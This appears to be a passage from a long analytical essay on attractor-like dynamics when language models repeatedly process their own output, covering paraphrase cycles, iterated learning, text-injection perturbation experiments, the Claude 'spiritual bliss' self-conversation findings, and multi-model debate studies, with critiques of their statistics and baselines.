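Scores were also high in other tasks, including 0.87 for translation between English and Chinese and 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style. But the instructions in these two tasks alternate, so even-numbered and odd-numbered versions would differ whatever the model did. The informative result is that successive versions in the same language or style became more alike. Polishing a text (0.86) and simplifying it (0.83) are better comparisons because the instruction stays the same.

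### How surprising is a cycle of two?

If the program always picks the most probable token and limits the length of the text, it will eventually enter a cycle, because a deterministic rule with finitely many states must repeat itself. Random sampling removes this guarantee, although choosing the most probable of ten candidates makes the procedure closer to deterministic. The useful evidence is how short the cycle is, how soon the loop reaches it, and how many starting texts lead to it.

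A random map provides a null model for all three. It gives each of $N$ texts a successor drawn at random from all $N$. Once the loop has visited $k$ different texts, the next one repeats an earlier text with probability $k/N$. The chance of completing $k$ steps without a repeat is therefore about $e^{-k^2/2N}$, which gives an average of $\sqrt{\pi N/2}$ steps before the first repeat. The repeat is equally likely to be any of the texts visited so far, so the mean cycle length is half that:

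$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi N}{8}}$$

In a random map on a million texts, the first repeat comes after about 1,250 steps on average, and the mean cycle length is about 630. A 15-round run has roughly one chance in 8,000 of repeating any text. On average, there is one two-text cycle for every two random maps, but only about one starting text in 800 leads to such a cycle. A paraphrasing loop that usually alternates between two texts within 15 rounds is therefore very unlike a random map.

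This comparison needs exact repeats or a null model that counts near-repeats in the same way. Grouping similar versions reduces $N$, and with only 20 distinguishable versions, the mean cycle length of a random map is about three.

The random map is also a weak baseline, because it ignores everything that makes one text a paraphrase of another. An alternative is a rewriter that has a fixed ranking of synonyms and always replaces each word with the highest-ranked synonym other than the word itself. If "safeguard" ranks first and "protection" second, each becomes the other, and any lower-ranked synonym becomes "safeguard". After one round, the text alternates between two versions, whatever synonyms it started with.

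The same rewriter would cycle through its top three synonyms if it had to avoid the last two versions. Wang and colleagues found a three-step cycle when they also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both the current and previous versions. They report that after the first round the models mostly replace words and phrases with synonyms, which is also consistent with this explanation. If different models rank synonyms similarly, alternating among them would not break the cycle.

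Wang and colleagues explain the cycles by invertibility, meaning that a text is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. Invertibility allows the model to return to the earlier text but doesn't make it do so. In the imaginary rewriter, the ranking and the instruction to change the text together cause the return. The resulting two-step cycle is a real attractor with a wide basin, but someone who already knew the ranking would learn from it only that the rewriter must change every word.

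If several paraphrases of one sentence led to the same pair of versions, that would be evidence of a basin in the real loops. The closest experiment by Wang and colleagues altered 5% of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonym replacement, 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and 0.62 with swapped words. They take the small effect of synonyms as a sign of a strong attractor. But because the edits never stopped, the loop had no time to recover, and the edits themselves may have made the versions differ. A perturbation test would edit one version once and then track the run's distance from an unedited run.

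### Convergence to the learner's bias

In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish proved a more general result about how a repeated process can end up at a preference. They studied iterated learning, in which each learner sees data that the previous learner produced and then produces data for the next, as in a game of telephone. All the learners start with the same prior, $p(h)$, which gives the probability they assign to each hypothesis before seeing any data. Each learner sees data $d$, draws a hypothesis with the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to it, and generates new data from that hypothesis. The chance of going from hypothesis $h$ to $h'$ in one generation is

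$$P(h' \mid h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\, p(d \mid h)$$

If $h$ follows the prior, the next hypothesis does too:

$$\sum_h p(h)\, P(h' \mid h) = \sum_d p(h' \mid d)\, p(d) = p(h')$$

The prior is therefore a stationary distribution, and under the usual conditions the chain converges to it from any starting point. After enough generations, the hypotheses reflect the learners' bias and retain nothing of the original data.

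For example, let the prior be 0.9 for X and 0.1 for Y. If the data carry no information, the chain is chain A from the first section, and if they identify the correct hypothesis 99% of the time, it is almost identical to chain B. The prior determines the long-run share of X, and the amount of information passed on determines how quickly the chain reaches that share. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) makes the point about speed for research on language, where the speed of convergence depends on how narrow the "bottleneck" between generations is.

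It also describes an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four generations, the answers converged on a straight line with a positive slope, whatever relationship the chain started with.

The theorem assumes that learners draw hypotheses in proportion to their probability. Learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis can exaggerate the bias. With uninformative data, they would choose X every time instead of 90% of the time. Small neural networks can amplify a bias too. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes work by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik on quantifiers, words such as "most" and "at least three". They ran 300 generations of ten networks each, starting from randomly generated quantifiers. The networks were biased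 towards monotone quantifiers, such as "at least three", which stay true when the number grows, and this bias became stronger over the generations.

Researchers can use the convergence of such chains to estimate a language model's priors, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) does.

A paraphrasing model does not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. It doesn't choose between explicit hypotheses, and it has to preserve the text's meaning, so the original sentence continues to affect the output. But *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites experiments showing similar dynamics in learners that are not Bayesian. When a rewriting loop converges on a certain style, we should first conclude that the model is biased toward that style. To show that the style also maintains itself, an experimenter has to move the text out of that style and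 see whether the loop returns to it.

### Injected text and the stochastic floor

Kaplanski pushed loops of this kind with measured amounts of text. GPT-4o-mini ran for 30 steps, and halfway through, a program injected between 5 and 400 tokens. He distinguishes the model from the rule that builds its next input. If $X_t$ is the text the model sees and $Y_t$ is its output, the append rule is

$$X_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}(X_t \,\Vert\, Y_t)$$

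where $\Vert$ joins two texts and "clip" keeps the last 12,000 characters, or about 3,000 tokens. The replace rule keeps only the output:

$$X_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}(Y_t)$$

The dialog rule appended each output as a labelled turn by one of two speakers. The model continued the text under the append rule, and either paraphrased it or summarised and negated it under the replace rule.

To classify where a run had got to, Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters into a vector representing their meaning, reduced the vectors to ten components with PCA, and sorted them into 12 clusters. He then measured three outcomes:

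1. Raw switching is the share of injected runs that end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same opening.
2. Net switching is raw switching minus the stochastic floor, the rate at which two undisturbed runs with the same opening end in different clusters.
3. Persistent escape requires a run to change cluster at the injection and still be away at the end. In the strict version, it must end in the same cluster that it jumped to.

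The main experiment used the append rule and 200 runs per dose. The injected text came from late in another run that had started from a different opening, so it resembled text the loop might have produced.

| Injected tokens | Raw switching | Net switching | Strict persistent escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 points | 9.0% |
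| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Even without an intervention, 34.7% of runs differed from their counterparts (the stochastic floor). With 20 tokens, about two runs in five switched, but most of those would have differed anyway. The raw switching rate passed 50% at about 40 tokens. This estimate is imprecise, with a bootstrap interval of 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the openings came from only five families of prompts.

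Interpreting Kaplanski's switching figures requires knowing how often runs with unrelated openings end in different clusters. He takes the plateau near 67% to mean that a substantial share of runs do not switch. But raw switching would stay below 100% even if the injection completely randomised the ending, because two unrelated runs sometimes end in the same cluster by chance. With three equally common clusters, complete randomisation gives 67%. The same baseline is needed to interpret his observation that net switching never reached 50 points, which would have required raw switching of about 85%.

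The injection had a smaller immediate effect than the raw switch rate suggests. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs jumped to another cluster when the text was injected. Of these, 32 ended in the cluster they had jumped to, 13 returned to their original cluster and 24 ended somewhere else. So at least 65 of the 134 runs counted as raw switches did not jump at the injection. The paper also reports that about 36% of runs jumped and ended outside their original cluster, but these counts give 56 runs (32 + 24), or 28%.

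The content of the injected text mattered as well as its length. In a pilot with 50 runs per condition, the raw switching rate was 54% with text from another run, 24% with a paragraph on an unrelated subject, and 18% with random words. The last two rates are below the main experiment's 34.7% floor, so that floor cannot simply be applied to the pilot. The reported switching rate for the pilot's controls is 0%, possibly because the analysis compared each control with itself.

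The same gap affects the results for dialogue. After five tokens of irrelevant text, the switching rate was 62%, and in one analysis it fell from 70% at 20 tokens to 58% at 400. Kaplanski interprets this as fragility. But natural divergence between dialogues would also produce a rate that starts high and does not rise as more irrelevant text is added, and the 0% control rate listed for dialogue cannot rule that out.

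He also found that dialogues became harder to redirect over time. After an injection at step 15, 78% switched, compared with 52% after one at step 25. But the runs had only four steps to drift apart after the later injection.

### When the injection becomes the state

Under the replace rule, between 94% and 100% of injected runs switched, even when the injected text was random words. Kaplanski points out that his procedure made switching almost automatic, so the high rate isn't good evidence of extreme sensitivity. The injected text replaced the model's output at that step, which under this rule is the entire next state. The injection therefore erased the old text and restarted the loop from the new text, whether it was 20 tokens long or 400.

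Moving a system to a new starting state is a legitimate experiment. If the loop drew every text to one common ending, the runs would have returned to it despite the overwrite. But the dose no longer measures the size of the perturbation, so the result cannot show how much text it takes to leave a basin.

Kaplanski therefore tried a second procedure, in which the model received the injected text for one step but its own output still became the next state. He calls the first procedure "overwrite" and the second "insert".

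| Loop | Overwrite, 80 tokens | Insert, 80 tokens | Overwrite, 200 tokens | Insert, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append: continue | 54% | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| Replace: paraphrase | 92% | 32% | 98% | 18% |
| Replace: summarise and negate | 90% | 18% | 92% | 12% |

The choice of procedure changed the switching rate by 60 to 80 percentage points with the replace rule, but by 14 to 34 points with the append rule, where neither procedure deletes the earlier text. Most of the apparent fragility of the replace loops therefore came from the update rule.

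The insert rates may not show any effect of the injection. The rates for the replace loops are below the 34.7% floor for the append loop, and the controls are again listed at 0%. Two independent undisturbed runs of each replace loop would supply the missing baseline.

### How long the injected text stays visible

In the main append experiment, the injected text left the 12,000-character memory 10 to 15 steps after it arrived. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with a 200,000-character limit, so that all the text stayed in memory throughout the run, and extended the doses to 3,000 tokens.

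| Injected tokens | Changed cluster at injection | Ended outside original cluster | Ended in the cluster they jumped to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The last two columns count only runs that had jumped at the injection. With the full history, half the runs left their original cluster for good after an injection of about 400 tokens. With the shorter memory, neither form of persistent escape occurred in half the runs at any dose tested.

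With the longer memory, the injected text was still in the context at the last step, so the perturbation never ended and the result doesn't show that longer memory makes the new basin more stable. The text acted like the steady current in Miller's circuit, which keeps the activity raised only while it flows. The shorter memory is closer to a proper perturbation test because the injected text eventually leaves the context, though what the model wrote in response to it may remain. Deleting only the injected passage from the full history, a few steps after the injection, would show how much of the escape depends on it.

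The jump rates at high doses are also weaker evidence than they appear. A 1,500-token injection is about 6,000 characters long, and the measurement covers only the last 4,000, so the text measured immediately after the injection is all injected material. Almost any such run will appear to have changed cluster before the model has written anything in response.

The last column dips oddly at 2,000 tokens, which could mean that pushes of this size lead to less stable basins than smaller or larger ones do. Kaplanski measured the dip as the share at 2,000 tokens minus the average of the shares at 1,500 and 3,000. At the end of the 30-step runs, it was −0.143 (95% interval −0.269 to −0.034).

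He first suspected that the injected text caused the dip, because the large doses joined outputs from several runs, but repeating a single output to the same length produced the same dip. Recording the destination cluster three steps later roughly halved the dip, to −0.065, because by then the measured text included some of the model's own writing. Finally, he continued the runs for another 50 steps with the clusters fixed, and the dip shrank to −0.039, with an interval from −0.158 to 0.068.

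Kaplanski concludes that the dip came from the short runs and the way he defined the destination, and that it does not show a lasting difference between attractors. This is probably right, but the final interval includes both zero and the original −0.143, so the longer runs do not rule out the dip. He also designed these checks after seeing the dip. His explanation that the other doses moved towards the 2,000-token result does not match his figures for the fixed clusters, where the share at 2,000 tokens rose from 31% to 46% and the shares at the other two doses changed much less.

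### What the clusters contain

Kaplanski calls a loop "attractor-like" if it passes at least three of four tests: its final cluster is predictable, its returns or its stays in one cluster exceed those in a null model, its level of recurrence holds under a different embedding model, and its states contract, return or collapse. The continuing loop and both replace loops pass his original version of the tests. He says the tests describe patterns in the measured text and do not prove that the model has attractors in the classical sense.

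A loop can pass the prediction test without being drawn towards an attractor. For the paraphrasing loop, a classifier given the state at step 10 predicted the final cluster with 90% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 60% on families of prompts that were not in its training data. Much of its success had come from recognising the kind of text the loop started with, which paraphrasing preserves.

Accuracy for the continuing loop fell only from 80% to 73%. Its runs clustered by style, such as sentimental narrative, policy discussion or technical tutorial, rather than by subject. This clustering is the best candidate for convergence among the loops, but a preference for certain styles would also produce it.

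The main results used K-means, which produces as many clusters as the analyst requests. HDBSCAN, which sets the number from the density of the data, found two groups in the continuing loop where K-means had produced 12. A switch between two of the 12 may therefore be movement within one larger group. The strict persistent escape rate at 400 tokens was 16% with 12 clusters, 10% with four and 39.5% with HDBSCAN. All three are below 50%, so the conclusion that most runs did not escape for good under the shorter memory is more reliable than any particular rate.

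The work is a preprint by one author, and its main results come from one small model, GPT-4o-mini. Kaplanski repeated some of the experiments with GPT-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, and found the same broad differences between the loops. He did not repeat the measurements of the stochastic floor, the 40-token threshold or persistent escape. The GPT-4o-mini results also varied with the opening prompt. In an earlier, smaller experiment, injecting 400 tokens switched eight of ten runs that began with practical advice but only one of ten that began with an emotional prompt.

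## Models talking to copies of themselves and to each other

A program can also feed a model its own text by running two copies and passing each copy's reply to the other as a user message. Both copies normally see the whole conversation, which keeps growing, so only a readout such as its subject or style can recur. In the best-known example, conversations between copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, repeatedly ended in expressions of spiritual rapture.

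### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card reporting its tests of two new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Section 5.5 describes conversations between two copies of Opus 4 that began with open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emojis or messages containing only blank space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It reported that the behaviour had emerged without intentional training and that the company had seen no comparable state.

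Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, an average of 95.7 times. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them and "dance" in 99%. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

Chance cannot explain these counts. But they are totals for whole conversations, so they don't show when the copies reached the end state or whether they stayed there. The 90% to 100% figure applies only to the opening stage, the talk about consciousness. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) gives a figure of over 90% for the whole progression, but the system card uses only the word "most" for the final stage.

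The open-ended prompts all gave the copies similar starting points. Anthropic's automated audits provided more distant ones, because they gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions still reached the bliss state within 50 turns, so the behaviour doesn't depend on an open-ended prompt. However, one would also expect this result from a constant bias that the task usually suppresses.

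In another version of the experiment, the copies could end the conversation, though nobody told them to. They often did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual stage. The option to stop adds a state that the conversation can't leave, and the copies usually reached it before the bliss state. The bliss state therefore appeared mainly when the program kept requesting replies.

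Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a similar sequence in *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview in Asterisk. He says the bliss state is the default outcome, especially for Opus, unless the prompt steers the conversation elsewhere. The copies discuss a topic until they reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion, and then converge on bliss. If this description is right, they may converge partly because they have finished the discussion but cannot end the conversation.

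### Where the bias comes from and how it grows

Alexander (2025) suggests in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, which made it "kind of a hippie". Hippies have a slight bias towards talking about consciousness, and the bias becomes obvious when many of them talk together. Two copies of Claude would amplify each other's bias in the same way.

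A simple model shows how much a small bias could grow. Let $b_t$ measure how spiritual the message at turn $t$ is. Suppose each copy passes on a fraction $g$ of what it has just read and adds a constant amount $\varepsilon$ of its own:

$$b_{t+1} = g\,b_t + \varepsilon$$

If $g$ is between 0 and 1, the conversation settles at

$$b_\infty = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-g}$$

A constant push could produce repetition in the diffusion model ELF by the same arithmetic. With $g = 0.95$, the final level is 20 times the bias in a single message, and a conversation that starts at zero reaches about 79% of that level in 30 turns. With $g = 0.8$, the final level is only five times the bias. A modest change in how closely the copies follow each other could therefore make the behaviour seem to disappear in a later version of the model.

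The model has an attractor at $b_\infty$, and unless $g$ is zero, the current message helps to determine the next one. This makes Alexander's explanation stronger than one based on a constant bias. It predicts that replacing every second message with a neutral one would largely stop the amplification, whereas a model with a constant bias would go on writing as before.

In *The Bliss Attractor*, Clara Collier, who interviewed Bowman for Asterisk, objects that a self-reinforcing loop should produce more and more output, yet these conversations dwindle to emojis and silence. The loop could amplify whatever the copies pass on, including brevity, but that would require a second small bias, towards short messages, which is less obvious in Claude's ordinary replies. Bowman's idea of a natural stopping point would explain the short messages more easily.

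Alexander's explanation covers how a bias grows but not where it comes from. It may come from a preference for subjects like consciousness. *The Bliss Attractor* cites the philosopher Robert Long, who points to the philosophical traits that Anthropic wrote into Claude's character. If Claude has such a preference, it should choose the subject over alternatives, do so in any setting where it is free to choose, and stay with it when it could leave. The endings at seven turns are consistent with a preference for discussing consciousness but fit poorly with a preference for the bliss state itself. A habit could also look like a preference, because a model can be likely to continue in a direction it would not choose.

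Another possibility is that nobody fully specified the character that Claude plays. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *The Void* (2025) that the "assistant" is an incomplete fictional character, which the model fills in from whatever its training provides. Without a human to give the conversation a purpose, little determines what the character should do. This account predicts that the behaviour will be less common when the model has a definite task or role. The 13% rate in the audits is consistent with this prediction, although those conversations also differed in length and in the kind of partner.

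One could test this account by measuring the model's activations. Ko and Geiping describe work by Lu and colleagues (2026), who identified an "assistant axis", a direction in a model's activations along which it drifts away from its usual character in long conversations, particularly those about itself. If the incomplete character is responsible, this drift should begin before the spiritual vocabulary appears. Drift that starts only afterwards may simply reflect what the model is writing about.

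*'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* considers the possibility that the bliss is a malfunction. Identical copies might confuse their identities, which would produce talk of the self dissolving. A model with limited memory might fall back on spiritual language because it requires less context. Or a model that can't determine whether it is conscious might adopt philosophies that reject the distinction between self and world. The first explanation makes the clearest prediction, which is that the behaviour should disappear when there is only one copy.

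### Later models settle on other subjects

Anthropic (2026) compared seven models in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. According to a summary of the card, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, each model again had 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself. The summary gives the most common topic for five of the seven models.

| Model | Most common topic | Approximate share |
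|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

In the 2026 figures, consciousness was the main topic in about 35% of Opus 4's conversations, whereas the earlier card had reported it in 90% to 100% of them. Both figures can be correct, because a conversation can touch on consciousness at the start and have a different main topic, and spiritual unity may have been a separate category. Comparisons between these models therefore need to use the same measure throughout, and the 2025 percentages cannot serve as a baseline for the 2026 ones.

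The subject changed from one generation to the next, but the later models still concentrated on one topic in about half of their conversations. In terms of the simple model, training may have changed the direction of $\varepsilon$ while leaving $g$ mostly unchanged, so the copies amplified a different bias. A constant preference for a new subject, without amplification, would produce the same table. Distinguishing these explanations would require tracking whether the topic becomes more dominant from turn to turn as the copies respond to each other.

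Anthropic also measured spiritual behaviour in its automated audits. Mythos Preview showed less of it than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to *Section 5* of the same summary. One might conclude from these results that the bliss state had faded.

### Five per cent in company, 98% alone

In *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, a post dated November 2026, Korpman argues that the test missed Claude's spiritual behaviour. Opus 4.5 scored 5% for spiritual behaviour in a conversation between two copies and 98% when a single copy wrote a monologue. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed a similar increase, and Opus 4.7 showed a smaller one. Korpman reports similar results for models from other companies.

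The monologue scores also fell in later models, to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8. The behaviour still returned in other kinds of monologue, including one that offered the model a menu of topics. Korpman concludes that Anthropic's experiment, which it repeated on models from Opus 4 to Fable 5.1, tests only one setting in which Claude might write this way.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that identical copies confuse their identities, because a monologue has no second copy. It also counts against the version of Alexander's explanation in which the copies reflect each other's enthusiasm. If that were the main cause, separating the copies should have reduced the behaviour.

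The broader version of the explanation could still be true, because a model that writes alone still reads its own earlier text. The feedback may be stronger in that case, since no one interrupts with a question. But neither the 5% nor the 98% tests this explanation, because it can be made to fit both after the fact. A better test would limit how much of its earlier text the model can see during a monologue. If the behaviour builds up through feedback, this limit should weaken it, whereas a constant bias should persist as long as the instructions remain visible.

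If Opus 4.5 preferred spiritual subjects, the preference should have appeared both when it was alone and in conversation, since it was free to choose its subject in both settings. A preference can still explain the results if the model has it only when alone, or if something suppresses it in conversation. The menu result supports a preference more strongly, because the model had other topics to choose from. However, a menu that mentions spirituality also puts the word into the context, so a fair test would vary the list and its order.

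The incomplete-character account explains the monologue well, because a model writing alone has no user and no role to respond to. It explains the 5% less well, because two copies in an open-ended conversation also have no human to guide them, and Opus 4 reached the bliss state under those conditions. Perhaps training gave Opus 4.5 a clearer idea of how to behave in conversation but did not change its monologues, though these scores cannot confirm that.

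A conversation and a monologue have different update rules, even with the same model, because the program labels and arranges the text differently. They may therefore have different attractors, just as Huginn's attractors can change with the prompt. The claim "Opus 4.5 has a bliss attractor" is incomplete unless it specifies the loop that feeds the model's output back to it.

Even within one loop, a low score does not show that an attractor is absent. The 5% is how often conversations reached the bliss state from ordinary openings. If those openings lay outside the state's basin, the copies would seldom reach it, but they might stay in it for a long time if they started inside the basin.

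### How one odd ending becomes an attractor

A survey posted online in February 2026 looked for similar states in models from many companies. Each model talked to a copy of itself for 30 turns under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", once for each of five opening prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and write code, while Grok 4.1 Fast ended up producing strings of invented technical words. Other conversations ended in silence, or in messages explaining why the model was no longer responding. The survey's author judged each model's end state to be roughly consistent across the five prompts.

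Five conversations are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 48% to 100% if all five end in the same way, and 0.5% to 72% if only one ends that way. The five prompts were also similar. All invited the model to talk freely, and Anthropic had used some of the same wording with Opus 4. Agreement among the five conversations is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after a different kind of opening.

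A single event can easily be called an attractor. In a conversation between two copies of Opus 4.5, one wrote that it had been a human facilitator all along, and a reader questioned whether this was an attractor state. The message began with the marker that opens the user's turn in Claude's chat format, so the model may have started writing the user's part. The other copy replied with a question, and the conversation stopped only because it reached the 30-turn limit. The survey's author replied to the reader that the announcement had appeared only once.

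Such events are common in a large enough survey. Suppose that every model has a 10% chance of ending any given conversation in some bizarre way that it will never repeat. The chance of at least one bizarre ending in five conversations is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

A survey of twenty such models would find a recurring end state in about eight of them, even though none has an attractor for it. Someone who names the end states after reading the transcripts can easily report all eight as discoveries. Researchers can avoid this by writing down what counts as the state before running new conversations, then having someone who does not know which model produced each conversation sort them.

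The survey's follow-up experiments on GPT-5.2 are more useful. When the author told the copies at the start to talk about climbing, the conversation began normally but again ended in an endless loop. The author then wrote a system prompt forbidding the usual systems and code. When the copies could choose any subject, they started normally but had produced a branching decision system by turn 22. When the author combined this prompt with the climbing instruction, all three runs stayed on climbing, though they became highly technical.

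The technical style persisted in these runs when the subject changed, so a quirk of the five prompts is a less likely explanation. But the prohibition stayed in the context and worked against the style throughout, so it was not a temporary disturbance. A model with a strong, constant bias toward technical detail could produce the style despite the prohibition, without any influence from the preceding messages.

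OLMo is a family of models whose developers also release intermediate versions from training, and some of those versions repeated themselves much more literally. At one stage of training, all five conversations ended up alternating exactly between two messages. This is a better candidate for a limit cycle in the recent text, because the repetition is exact and doesn't depend on how someone labels the topic of a conversation. The final version had no distinctive end state, although some of its conversations became a series of farewells.

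Another reader measured repetition by compressing the transcript files. Files from the current commercial models mostly shrank by a factor of 9 to 18, those from many OLMo versions by 20 to 57, and those from pairs of different models by only 3 to 4. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text, but high compression alone doesn't show an attractor, because the output of a program that always printed the same sentence would compress even more.

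The survey left out GPT-4o, whose conversations with itself ended differently depending on how they started. A reader ran about 30 conversations between copies from open-ended prompts, and most ended in repeated bullet points about some technology. Another reader found that conversations reliably turned mystical if one side already had a mystical persona. Both endings would be hard to explain with a single constant bias. But the persona's messages stayed in the context, so they could have kept the conversation mystical without any basin of attraction.

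### Debates that end in different places

Ko and Geiping studied conversations more systematically. Two models debated each of 20 topics, including school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty, for 20 turns. One received reasons to support a position and the other reasons to oppose it. In self-play, both debaters were copies of the same model. The main self-play comparison includes eight models, one of which, Claude Opus 4.5, ran for only ten turns because of its cost.

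A separate program converted every message into a vector of 384 numbers representing its meaning. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average vector for each topic so that debates would not look different merely because their topics differed. They then plotted the average path of each model's debates. The paths began together and gradually separated, and each model's endpoints (the vectors of the final messages) occupied a different region.

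To measure the separation, they first computed the spread of model $A$'s endpoints, the average squared distance from their centre $\mu_A$:

$$W(A) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i \lVert s_{A,i} - \mu_A \rVert^2$$

They then computed the average squared distance between one of $A$'s endpoints and one of model $B$'s:

$$d^2(A,B) = \frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i,j} \lVert s_{A,i} - s_{B,j} \rVert^2$$

The basin separation score divides this distance, for the nearest other model, by $A$'s own spread:

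$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's.

But the score can never be below 1. Expanding the squares gives

$$\frac{d^2(A,B)}{W(A)} = 1 + \frac{W(B)}{W(A)} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

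The first term is always 1, the second is never negative, and only the third depends on the distance between the centres. Two models with identical centres and equal spreads would score 2, which is higher than the scores of four of the eight models. The published spreads can be used to calculate what each model would have scored if its centre had coincided with its nearest neighbour's.

| Model | Spread | Nearest neighbour | Score | Score with the same centre |
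|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.072 | GPT-4o mini | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.138 | Gemini Flash | 2.39 | 1.52 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.300 | Gemini Flash | 2.31 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.143 | Gemini Flash | 2.05 | 1.50 |
| Claude Opus | 0.574 | Gemini Flash | 1.84 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.384 | Gemini Flash | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.312 | Gemini Flash | 1.55 | 1.23 |
| Nemotron | 0.375 | Gemini Flash | 1.50 | 1.19 |

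Gemini Flash's high score therefore comes mostly from how tightly its own endpoints cluster. Its distance from GPT-4o mini adds only 1.09.

The differences between models still appear to be real. Nemotron exceeds its same-centre score by 0.31, whereas chance differences between the centres would add only about 0.06 if the 20 topics behaved like independent samples. Another test checked, in a two-dimensional projection, whether each endpoint is closer to others from the same model than to those from another model. The score was 0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is weak clustering, but randomly relabelling the endpoints almost never produced a score that high ($p < 0.001$).

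Ko and Geiping also checked whether the result depended on their set-up. The models still separated when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", so the assigned positions did not cause the pattern. For selected settings, they ran the debates with three random seeds and got similar endpoints. The broad pattern also remained when they used a different program to produce the vectors.

### Stable differences between models

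These checks are good evidence that models have stable conversational habits, but they do not show that anything draws a conversation back to those habits. If Chain A used styles instead of topics, it would also give each model a separate region of endpoints, and would do so again with a new seed or a neutral role.

The gradual separation of the paths is some evidence against such a simple process, which would make the models differ fully starting with their first replies. The conversation's history seems to matter, but it could matter in several ways. For instance, a shared opening statement could lose its influence as more text accumulates.

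An attractor should also bring different starting points together. Ko and Geiping found that the spread across topics grew between the first and last turns for five of the eight models, by factors of 1.3 to 2.6, and fell for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. The growth is weaker evidence against an attractor than it looks. Six models have exactly the same spread at turn 1, which suggests that this turn was the shared opening statement. The openings all followed a similar form, so it would be fairer to measure the change from the first real reply. Ko and Geiping describe the regions as broad and use "attractor-like" by analogy with dynamical systems.

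It is also unclear whether the debates had settled after 20 turns. Across all conversations, average agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the last three, on a scale from −1 to 1, while rebuttals became less common. The debaters grew friendlier, as the copies of Claude had, but averages from the start and end of a debate cannot show whether the change had stopped, so some debates might have ended differently after 40 turns.

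### The pull between different models

Ko and Geiping also paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the two models' self-play endpoints on a topic, and let $m_{A|B}$ be $A$'s endpoint after debating $B$. The pull on $A$ is

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means $A$ did not move towards $B$'s endpoint, and a value of 1 means it moved the whole way along the line between them. The averages ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Ko and Geiping conclude that Haiku is hard to move and pulls its partners towards it, while GPT-4.1 nano is easy to move.

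Zero is the wrong baseline, however, because random variation alone produces a positive pull. Suppose that $B$ has no influence, so that $m_{A|B}$ is just another run of $A$'s usual behaviour. If $s_A$ happened to land unusually far from $B$, the new run will probably land closer. If it happened to land unusually close, the distance in the denominator is smaller, but on average the new run still appears to have moved towards $B$. With run-to-run variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, and a true distance $D$ between the models' average endpoints on that topic, the expected pull is approximately

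$$\alpha_0 \approx \frac{\sigma_A^2}{D^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

If the three quantities are equal, a model that ignores its partner completely would still have a pull of about one third, which is higher than Haiku's average. The formula also gives a larger baseline to a model whose output varies more from run to run, so part of the difference between GPT-4.1 nano and Haiku could come from randomness. Repeating self-play on every topic would make it possible to estimate these variances and a stochastic floor like the one in Kaplanski's injection experiments.

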